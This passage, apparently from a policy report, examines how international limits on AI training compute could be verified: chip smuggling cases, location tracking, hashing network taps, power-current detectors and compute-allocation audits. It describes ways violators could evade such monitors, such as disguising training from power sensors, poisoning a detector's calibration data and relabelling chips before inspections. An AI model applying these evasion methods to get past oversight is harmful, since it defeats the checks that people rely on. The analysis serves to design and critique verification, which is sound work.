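Criminal cases give more detail, though most of it is alleged. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two other men linked to the company. According to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors allege in the indictment that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers at the men's direction, and that at least $510 million worth went to China. One man pleaded guilty in November, another has pleaded not guilty and the third remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

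EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China. They also allege that some of the accused men altered serial-number labels before US officials visited that December. If the allegations are true, inspectors cannot verify a chip register by counting boxes and reading labels. They would have to switch the machines on and test them, or use seals that show tampering.

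In October prosecutors charged a California dealer with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million through Malaysia and Singapore. According to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, one of his orders was for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million. If the other servers cost the same and each held eight chips, a standard configuration, the total was roughly 8,500 H100s. That would be almost enough from one dealer to fill the 10,000-chip site in the table, although the chips may have gone to many buyers.

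In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager they called the central figure, in a case involving 130 servers containing the company's B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly entered China.

Lawful trade can be almost as hard to follow. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* cites figures from 2025 in which Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1% of its chips. Sellers ship most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore directly to other countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years for data centres in Malaysia. US officials checked the company in June 2025, but suspicions continued that it had diverted chips to China,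 which it denies.

A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad without moving any. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented machines could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. A limit on the chips inside a country's borders would miss these machines, much as Allied inspectors in Germany missed the flying school at Lipetsk in Russia.

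On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department responded with a rule that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s, whether in one data centre or several linked ones. On the assumptions used above, that many chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days and 10^25 in just over a year. The rule writes a compute threshold into law, nearly fifty times higher than the 16 chips in Scher and colleagues' draft, but it isn't an agreed cap, because Washington imposed it alone and companies can exceed the figure with a licence.

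### Making chips report their location

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exporters to keep track of advanced chips after selling them abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to comply: inspections, statements by companies, or signals from the chips themselves.

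Location signals work by timing. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message only that chip can answer correctly, then measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,500 km away. Several such computers can narrow down the area, though not to a particular building.

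In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account. But on 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install software that can report the chips' location for government audits, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The announcement makes the claim of infeasibility hard to sustain, at least for customers who cooperate, but it does not show that the software would withstand a government that held the chips and wanted to falsify the reports.

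The law might not require location signals. A House committee approved the bill 42–0 in March after amending it so that location tracking was no longer compulsory, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lists "periodic on-site audits" as one acceptable method. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that owners who know when an audit is coming can move things beforehand. The Super Micro case supports that objection, since the alleged relabelling took place just before an official visit.

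A separate bill, which the Senate passed in May, would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their reports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Such rewards could help most with small hidden clusters, which satellites cannot find.

By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it. The version Eastland describes requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring. It would cover chips sent abroad in future, so it would do little to locate those that smugglers have already delivered. Location signals also can't show whether a chip has failed or its owner has switched it off or disconnected it. Inspectors would have to examine the chip on site to find out, and the bill gives the United States no right to do that in China.

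## Checking what declared chips are used for

A government could register all its AI chips, keep them in monitored data centres and still use them to train a forbidden model. The chips that run existing models for customers can also train new ones, so counting chips does not verify a cap on use. Iran's centrifuges posed a similar problem because the same machines could enrich uranium to 3.67% or 60%, but inspectors could measure how enriched the uranium was. A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy, encrypt or carry away on a disk, and the chips that trained it look the same afterwards.

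*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, lists both the amount of compute and how it is allocated as things that states could verify now or soon. Allocation is harder to verify because inspectors have to learn something about the software running on the chips, which is among a company's most valuable secrets. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, verification inside data centres looks possible within a few years, given a serious effort. One approach would need purpose-built monitoring hardware and a separate data centre that both sides had checked, where they could run tests without seeing each other's secrets.

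### Snapshots of a model in training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme that many later designs draw on. Firmware, the software built into a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, its internal numbers, from the chip's memory. The chip could store a hash instead, which is a short string computed from the weights. The hash changes if anyone alters the weights, but nobody can practically reconstruct the weights from it.

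The developer would keep a transcript of each large training run, including its data, code, settings and periodic copies of the weights. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, check them for tampering and read their logs. For each snapshot in the logs, the developer would have to show which declared run produced it.

Inspectors could test the developer's answer by re-execution, which means rerunning a declared computation on trusted hardware to check that it gives the recorded result. They could start from one saved copy of the weights, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether the result matches the next saved copy, without repeating a whole run costing millions of dollars. Once they accepted the transcript, they could calculate the run's total FLOP from the model's design and the amount of data, and compare it with the limit.

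Suppose 1% of a country's chips have taken part in a forbidden run, and each has logged a snapshot of it. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random, the chance that they find at least one of these is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

This is the formula for sampling sites, simplified for a stock so large that removing 300 chips hardly changes the odds. A sample of 300 would be enough for a stock of 100,000 chips or ten million, as long as the violator used 1% of them. But a forbidden run needs a fixed amount of computing, so it can use a smaller share of the chips as the stock grows. In a stock of one million H100s, a violator could use 1,000 of them, or 0.1%, and reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. Inspectors would then have to sample about 3,000 chips for the same 95% chance of detection.

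Developers might also split a forbidden run into pieces that each fall below the limit. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist conclude that cloud companies could probably detect this from what they could realistically observe. Shavit's transcripts would help by showing when a run continues from the final weights of another.

The scheme's main weakness is that inspectors must rely on the monitored chips to log accurately. If the owner can change the firmware, they may omit or falsify log entries.

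### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) describes six approaches, which it calls layers. One relies on trusting the chips, and the other five are alternatives to that. The working paper draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts.

| Layer | How it would expose a violation | What inspectors must rely on |
|---|---|---|
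| Security features in the chips | Chips record their own work for confidential analysis | The monitored chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The taps and a separate trusted cluster |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, to check that the declared work accounts for all activity | The sensors and a separate trusted cluster |
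| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Someone's willingness to come forward |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Staff being unable to lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Evidence that other countries may be unable to check |

Only the first layer requires inspectors to trust the chips they are monitoring. It depends on secure boot, a feature that restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could then record the chip's work. Nvidia and other designers already offer versions of secure boot, along with Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without revealing the data to each other. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot project with the AI company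 Anthropic and the privacy-software group OpenMined.

But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could hack the current versions. The manufacturer also normally decides which software to approve, so Chinese inspectors might have to trust Nvidia and American inspectors might have to trust Huawei. The parties could transfer that authority to someone else, but they would still need confidence in how the manufacturer had built the chip. If they found the chip insecure, they might have to replace it.

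Inspectors could add some network taps and sensors to data centres whose chips they did not trust, although the most thorough taps would require new hardware next to the chips. Inspectors would need to trust this equipment, but a current meter is much easier to examine than an advanced processor.

The three layers that depend on people could begin with little preparation. A large AI project employs many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. Iraq admitted to putting biological agents in weapons only after a defection. But inspectors can't know in advance whether anyone will come forward, since that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

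At each layer, inspectors must confirm four things: that the declared work happened as described, that the rules permitted it, that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and that there are no large undeclared sites. A violator will cheat where detection is least likely. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a violation with three of these checks and a 30% chance with the fourth, their chance of catching that violator is about 30%. More layers help only if they cover the weakest check. Three independent methods that each catch a violation half the time would together catch it about 88% of the time.

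Baker and colleagues designed these layers to oversee work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. At the speed assumed earlier, 3,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 10^25 FLOP. The layers therefore suit a limit of 10^25 or higher much better than Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24. Baker and colleagues think chip features and network taps might also detect some smaller uses. Sensors probably would not, because a small job could fall within their margin of error. A small project might also involve too few people for any of them to report it.

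### Recording, re-execution and judgement

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) presents a detailed design for a network tap. The tap would go on every cable that carries data between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world.

The device hashes the data passing through it and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The company stores the data for as long as the agreement requires. It can't later replace an incriminating record with an innocent one, because the new record would produce a different hash.

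Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random, and the company has to send the matching data to a separate, secured computing cluster. The cluster reruns the declared model on the declared inputs to check whether it produces the recorded outputs. If a company has misreported 0.1% of its records, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one misreported record, however many records there are.

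A matching result proves only that the company described its work accurately. A company might declare a forbidden run and hope that nobody notices, so the secured cluster must also test the work against the rules, for example by calculating how much compute a training run used or checking whether a model had the required approval. Cankaya and colleagues leave these last two stages to other researchers and concentrate on the recording.

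The company's secrets would enter the secured cluster, but very little information would leave it, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". Like the covers on New START's re-entry vehicles, this would let inspectors check a claim without exposing much else. The company may worry that the tests will extract its secrets unless it can read them beforehand, although a one-word result can reveal very little. But reading them may also help it work out how to pass while breaking the rules.

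Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. A passive optical splitter sends part of the light carrying the hashes down a second fibre, where the company can confirm that the inspectors receive nothing else. The two sides also generate random numbers together with a digital coin flip. The device uses these numbers to overwrite parts of each message's addressing information where the company could hide data, and it removes signals hidden in the timing of messages. Cankaya and colleagues avoid shared processors because a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others found no single technique that could give enough assurance against tampering by a highly capable adversary.

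Cankaya and colleagues specify a design for the device but do not report building it. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small sum for parts.

Even a working device would only make it hard to send the results of a forbidden run out of the data centre over the monitored cables. It would not directly stop the run, and inspectors would still need to watch for disks and hidden transmitters. Re-execution is also imperfect. AI chips don't always produce exactly the same output when they repeat a computation, so inspectors may have to accept small differences, and a company could hide information in them. Baker and colleagues add that a company could design code or data to pass a partial re-run while concealing what it had done. They consider detecting such fakes an open research problem.

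Inspectors must also check whether the declarations cover everything the chips did. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and its declared jobs account for 85% of capacity, but sensors show that 95% was in use. The difference is equivalent to 1,000 chips doing undeclared work.

### A current sensor on one chip

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a preprint dated 24 November, reports a test of whether electrical measurements could expose undeclared training. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of readings while the chip sat idle, ran a small language model as it would for customers, or trained one. Kimpson also disguised training in five ways: alternating between training and serving customers, running both as separate processes that shared the chip, varying the timing of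 the training steps, padding the work, and lowering the chip's power limit.

Earlier researchers had used labelled examples to teach software to recognise when chips were being used for training. Kimpson reports that their programs did well until the operator disguised the training in certain ways that were not in the examples. Detection then fell to 43% in the worst case tested by Rahman and Tajdari, and to between 48 and 88% in one case tested by Gargiulo and Kulp. A second check in Gargiulo and Kulp's study restored it to at least 98%.

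Kimpson's software learned only from recordings of permitted work and raised an alarm when the electrical current looked different. A violator would have to make training look like the declared work, which is harder than making it look unlike typical training. On the test day, the recordings contained 192 episodes of training, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, hidden among periods of customer service. Kimpson excluded four that were cut off by the end of a recording. The software detected the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

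That is a very good result for one chip, but at a site with 10,000 chips the same rate would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A large forbidden run would set off alarms on many chips at once, so inspectors might be able to ignore isolated alarms, but an experiment on a single chip can't show how well that would work. The rate is also very uncertain because it is based on one false alarm.

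The recordings of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips, are a more serious weakness. The software learns what permitted work looks like from one set of recordings, then sets its alarm threshold at the level that 95% of readings from a second set fall below. When Kimpson added 18 five-second pieces of training to the 340 pieces in the second set, the threshold rose so far that the software completely missed one of the disguised runs, in which the chip trained and served customers side by side. The added pieces caused no extra false alarms that might have warned the inspectors. A test with undisguised training would not have revealed the problem either, because the software still flagged more than 99% of it.

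Inspectors could cause a similar failure by accident. When Kimpson trained the software only on recordings of the chip generating text but set the threshold using idle periods as well, it raised no alarm during any of the 188 episodes. A test with undisguised training exposed this mistake, because the software flagged only 0.17% of it. When he left idle periods out of both steps, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which would be obvious to inspectors. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chips were doing throughout the initial recordings, since they might not notice a flawed recording later.

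Kimpson assumed that the operator could not touch the probe and did not tailor its disguises to beat his detector. His method distinguishes training from other work but does not measure the size of a training run. It would therefore suit a rule that a data centre may only run existing models, but it could not by itself enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone only weakly constrain total hidden computation, because an operator can change how much energy each operation uses.

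### Reporting how companies divide their compute

Proposals from November 2026 rely more on company records and auditors than on new hardware. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that leading AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants to slow the development of advanced AI.

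Verified reports would make it possible to cap the share of compute that a company spends on AI research. Lifland gives 10% as an example. The cap would cover experiments as well as the training of finished models, so a company could not spend unlimited compute on improving its methods while waiting for permission to start a large training run. But because the limit is a percentage, a company that doubled its stock of chips could also double the compute it spends on research.

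Lifland's example would apply at all times. The Institute for Progress suggests a conditional version, in which officials would decide which kinds of automated AI research were dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications.

In the reports that Dean and Larsen (2026) describe in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a company would log every computing job, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Research logs would also include the code and data, and would identify any other jobs or AI agents the job had started. Logs of work for customers would record which model the company used and how much text it processed, with transcripts unless the customer's terms forbade keeping them. The company would also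 note whether it later trained on any of this material.

It would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, estimate how much capacity had been idle, and classify the jobs using both AI and human reviewers. The most important distinction is between capabilities research, which makes AI models more powerful, and everything else. In an invented example from Dean and Larsen, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities work. Under a policy of slowing down, it uses 20% for that work and 51% for serving customers.

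The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and a list of discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute in that group really belonged to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including some of it. But readers would still have to recognise such a project from the company's own description.

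Dean and Larsen want companies to face penalties for false reports. Under their proposal, companies would first include the figures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law. The figures would later move into financial disclosures or regulations with stronger penalties. Dean and Larsen expect this to encourage internal checks, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure their statements were true. Executives might still lie, or staff might conceal work from them.

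A company could also understate its research without lying outright, by using another firm's computers or choosing convenient classifications. Lifland says auditors must verify both that the compute they can see is divided as reported and that the company isn't using other compute they can't see.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have much stronger reasons to cheat during one. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. This is their estimate, not the result of a trial audit. If the 6% is a share of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 10% for research might really be using 16%. That would exceed Lifland's example cap by more than half but remain far below the 66% in the invented example.

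The same error would matter much more under a limit on individual training runs. For a company with one million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in about five days. Such disclosures could therefore help show that a company had greatly changed its priorities, but they could not rule out a single forbidden run.

Auditors also need a definition of capabilities research. Dean and Larsen would include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but they admit they can't draw a precise line. For example, a method for finding mistakes in a model's reasoning could make the model both safer and more capable. A broad definition would restrict useful safety research, while a narrow one would encourage companies to relabel capabilities research as something else.

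In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a way to avoid some of these judgements. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Minimum shares should be easier to check because, as Baker and colleagues note, inspectors can skip some tasks when a company only has to prove what it did with its chips, not what it didn't do. A customer could still use a company's models to produce training data and send it back, so companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

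For the safety share, auditors would check whether the company had published its code and results, instead of judging each project's purpose. A company that used this compute to make its models more powerful would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But it might keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum safety share of about 5%, let companies withhold code that reveals a model's design, and raise the minimum only if the arrangement seemed to be producing safety research.

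## Why a fixed compute limit weakens as algorithms and chips improve

Even if every developer obeyed a limit on training compute and inspectors could prove it, models trained within the limit would still become more capable each year, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer calculations. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although it also includes better training data.

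If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year, then after t years a run of C operations achieves as much as

E = C × a^t

operations would have achieved with the original methods. After three years of progress at three times a year, a run at a limit of 10^25 FLOP would match one of 2.7×10^26 FLOP by the old methods. At six times a year it would match about 2.2×10^27, more than the loosest of the 2025 proposals would have allowed at the start. Nobody would have broken a rule.

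The hardware needed for a violation also shrinks. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, the hardware needed falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln a years. A capability that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need 1,000 after 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, or after 1.3 years if it improves sixfold. Satellites cannot reliably find sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s.

### How fast the requirement falls

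In 2024, Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI and his colleagues published the best-known estimate, a threefold improvement each year. They fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Ho wrote in February 2026, gives the range as 1.5 to 64 times. Ho also concedes that the 2024 model assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, and that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

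Part of the difficulty is that AI systems soon score close to 100% on any standard test, or benchmark, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They assumed that a model's position on the scale, S, depends on its training compute F as

S = k ln F + b

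where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed S falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They put Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives about six times a year. But they could estimate k only from three families of Meta's Llama models, which separately imply five, four and twenty times a year. The full range runs from 1 to 50. When they looked at the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, they got about nine times, with a range of 3 to 40.

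The highest estimates are for matching a capability another developer has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute that produced the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it tracks the models that reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, or about 60 in an average using the author's own weights. The author expects a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. In the longer version, he acknowledges that the data leave out proprietary models whose training compute is unknown, and says this probably makes his estimate too low.

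Catching up is probably faster because a follower can copy published methods and train on a leading model's answers. The faster rate therefore matters most if a limit is meant to stop other developers from reproducing an existing dangerous model. If the limit is meant to prevent abilities that no model has yet, the rate for leading models matters more.

Newer estimates haven't settled the rate. In February 2026, Ho's own guess was ten times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, including the extra training that developers give a model after its main run. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined four estimates into a rate of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli relied mainly on how quickly the compute needed to run a model has fallen, so his figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

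### Would progress continue at this rate under a cap?

All these estimates describe a period when developers were using far more compute every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at about five times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Because research also needs this much compute, a cap might slow the progress that would otherwise undermine it.

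The best evidence for this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. Together, the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding others from published research brought the total to less than a factor of 100, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's 2024 work implied for 2012 to 2023.

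Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to innovations that save more compute as models grow. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor to reach a modest level of performance but 29 times less to reach a higher one. When they extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from applying a few old discoveries to ever larger training runs, which a cap would prevent.

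Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when model size and the amount of data are held fixed. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP after three years would match a run of about 4.1×10^25 FLOP at the start, and the hardware needed would take 4.9 years to fall tenfold.

This is probably too low for a world under a cap. The experiments behind the explanation used less than 10^18 FLOP, and applying their results to 2023 levels means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Ho also thinks that better data may explain most of the progress, and a limit on training runs would not stop data from improving. Developers could also use a large model trained before the cap to teach smaller ones, which is called distillation. In one early case, the smaller model kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation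 can bring a capped model closer to its teacher's abilities but can't by itself take it past them. Ho adds that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress depends mainly on scale.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the original researchers used in their experiments on each. About half would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or under a limit of eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no calculations, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics.

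His figures leave out failed experiments and later full-scale tests, so they understate the resources used to develop the innovations. But the researchers had little reason to economise and might have managed with less. The study covers only published methods for the main training run, and leading companies keep many of their methods secret.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether more researchers could make up for less compute, using data on staff, wages and compute at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Researchers substitute easily for compute in their basic model, but hardly at all in a second model, which assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, some based on guesswork, and can't show which model is right.

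Even the second model supports a cap on the size of training runs less than it seems to. In that model, the number of useful experiments is proportional to research compute divided by the size of a leading training run. A cap keeps that size down, so companies that keep buying chips can run more of these experiments every year. Capping run size alone might therefore not slow research at all, but capping the total compute used for research would.

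Tadepalli considers whether AI systems could take over the research and keep speeding it up with a fixed stock of chips. This happens in 49% of his simulations, a figure he warns is not a probability. His model leaves out shortages of compute for training or experiments, which a cap would create. Nobody has observed AI research under a binding cap, so a government that assumed progress would slow to 1.6 times a year would be taking a considerable risk.

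### Limiting research as well

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a method once people know it. Governments could at least try to recover chips from hidden sites.

Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the research restrictions in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Barnett adds that they could keep track of researchers and question them regularly. Few people can advance the most capable models, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

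The main objection is that such research leaves little to inspect. Half of the 36 innovations Barnett studied could have been developed with eight chips, the number in one standard server. Researchers could also move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A government that kept inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of its classified laboratories too, and a government with no secret programme would struggle to prove it. If AI systems could do the research, interviews with people would reveal much less.

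Barnett acknowledges that limits on research would delay the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. Inspectors would also have the same trouble auditors have in telling safety research from capabilities research.

A limit on research compute would avoid some of these problems, since inspectors could measure chips instead of judging ideas. Barnett (2025) gives the example of a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month, which a single H100 would use in about 29 days at the speed assumed earlier. He concludes that only very tight limits would have slowed past progress dramatically. But excluding methods that needed almost no compute, the amount used to develop new methods has been growing by about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and looser limits might begin to have an effect. This depends on whether researchers need the extra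 compute or use it only because it is available.

### Methods that accumulate while large runs are barred

Suppose a company completes a training run of 10^26 FLOP just before governments ban large runs for three years. During the ban, its researchers make training three times as efficient each year. When the ban ends, a run of the same size achieves what would have taken 2.7×10^27 FLOP with the old methods, a 27-fold jump without any more chips. If the company has also acquired enough chips for a run ten times as large, the jump is 270-fold. Without the ban, these gains would have arrived over several generations of models, and people could have tested each one before the next appeared.

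Lifland calls this build-up a "software overhang". He also worries that China might steal the unused methods, or that they might spread to others, who could use them without waiting for the restriction to end. The methods would be lawful preparation for exceeding the limit, like the warheads that both sides kept in storage under New START. This is one reason he prefers to cap the compute that companies use for research.

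A limit that still permits smaller runs should reduce the surprise, because developers would use new methods in those runs and officials could see the results. However, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the most important methods may show little benefit until someone tries them at large scale. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, so the real jump could be much smaller than the arithmetic suggests. Nobody would know its size until the first big run. Governments could limit the danger by raising the threshold in steps and testing the models trained at each step.

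### Faster chips, scattered sites and longer answers

Faster chips make a limit expressed in FLOP cheaper to break, but they don't weaken the limit itself, since a run still takes the same number of calculations. According to Barnett (2025), performance per dollar improves by about 1.3 times a year. Combined with algorithmic progress of three times a year, this cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 annually. A violation that takes 800 H100s a year and costs about $25 million in 2025 prices would cost roughly $420,000 after three years.

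Better chips would directly weaken a limit on the number of chips, unless the limit counted H100-equivalents and the parties kept agreeing on how many H100s each new chip was worth.

Developers can also spread a run over many sites. They usually put the chips in one building because chips in a training run normally exchange large amounts of data as they adjust the model. Newer methods, such as those used to train the 2024 model INTELLECT-1, reduce how much the sites have to exchange. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together complete a large run. Sixteen such sites could reach 10^27 FLOP in about a year, and each would be only half the size that satellites can reliably detect. The paper argues that this might be possible but does not test it.

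Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could exchange data freely within the group but send out only enough to deliver text to customers, which is far too little for groups to train a model together. At declared sites, inspectors could check the cables without seeing the company's code. For unregistered clusters, Barnett's 2026 paper mentions a limit on total memory, and internet providers could look for unusual transfers between sites, although a skilled violator might disguise them.

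A limit on training also does not count the compute that a model uses when it answers. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply. In data that Ho and colleagues collected, every model that set a capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A research summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the improvement as comparable to the Transformer's on at least some benchmarks. Ho estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from roughly ten times the training compute, so a reasoning model trained with 10^25 FLOP might do as well on those tests as an older kind of model trained with 10^26.

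Running a model is getting cheaper as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that better algorithms cut the cost by a factor of about three each year, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. The same budget therefore buys longer answers or more copies of the model.

Governments could respond by monitoring the models that data centres run as well as those they train. Barnett points out that dangerous abilities may appear only when a model uses a great deal of compute to answer, in which case it would need a large cluster that inspectors were already watching. But a leading model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so a limit on training does nothing to contain a model that is already dangerous in ordinary use.

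### Lowering the limit on a schedule

To hold capability steady, the parties would have to divide the limit by the rate of progress every year. The table starts from a limit of 10^25 FLOP and uses the same speed per chip as before.

| Annual progress | Limit needed after three years | H100s that could reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 FLOP | 800 |
| 1.6 times | 2.4×10^24 FLOP | 190 |
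| 3 times | 3.7×10^23 FLOP | 29 |
| 6 times | 4.6×10^22 FLOP | 4 |
| 10 times | 10^22 FLOP | 1 |

Lowering the limit preserves its purpose but makes it much harder to verify. At a rate of six times a year, four chips could be enough to violate the limit after three years, and even the strict draft by Scher and colleagues lets owners keep 16 unregistered chips. The parties would have to register smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett expects the whole approach to fail if a single consumer chip can ever train a dangerous model.

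The parties would also have to agree on how fast to lower the limit. If they cut it to a third each year and progress was sixfold, a run at the limit would still be eight times as effective after three years. If progress was only 1.6-fold, they would ban a lot of harmless work. They could measure progress each year and adjust the limit, but the estimates are so uncertain that either side could find experts to support the figure it wanted. American agencies had a similar disagreement over how to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, although their range of error was much smaller.

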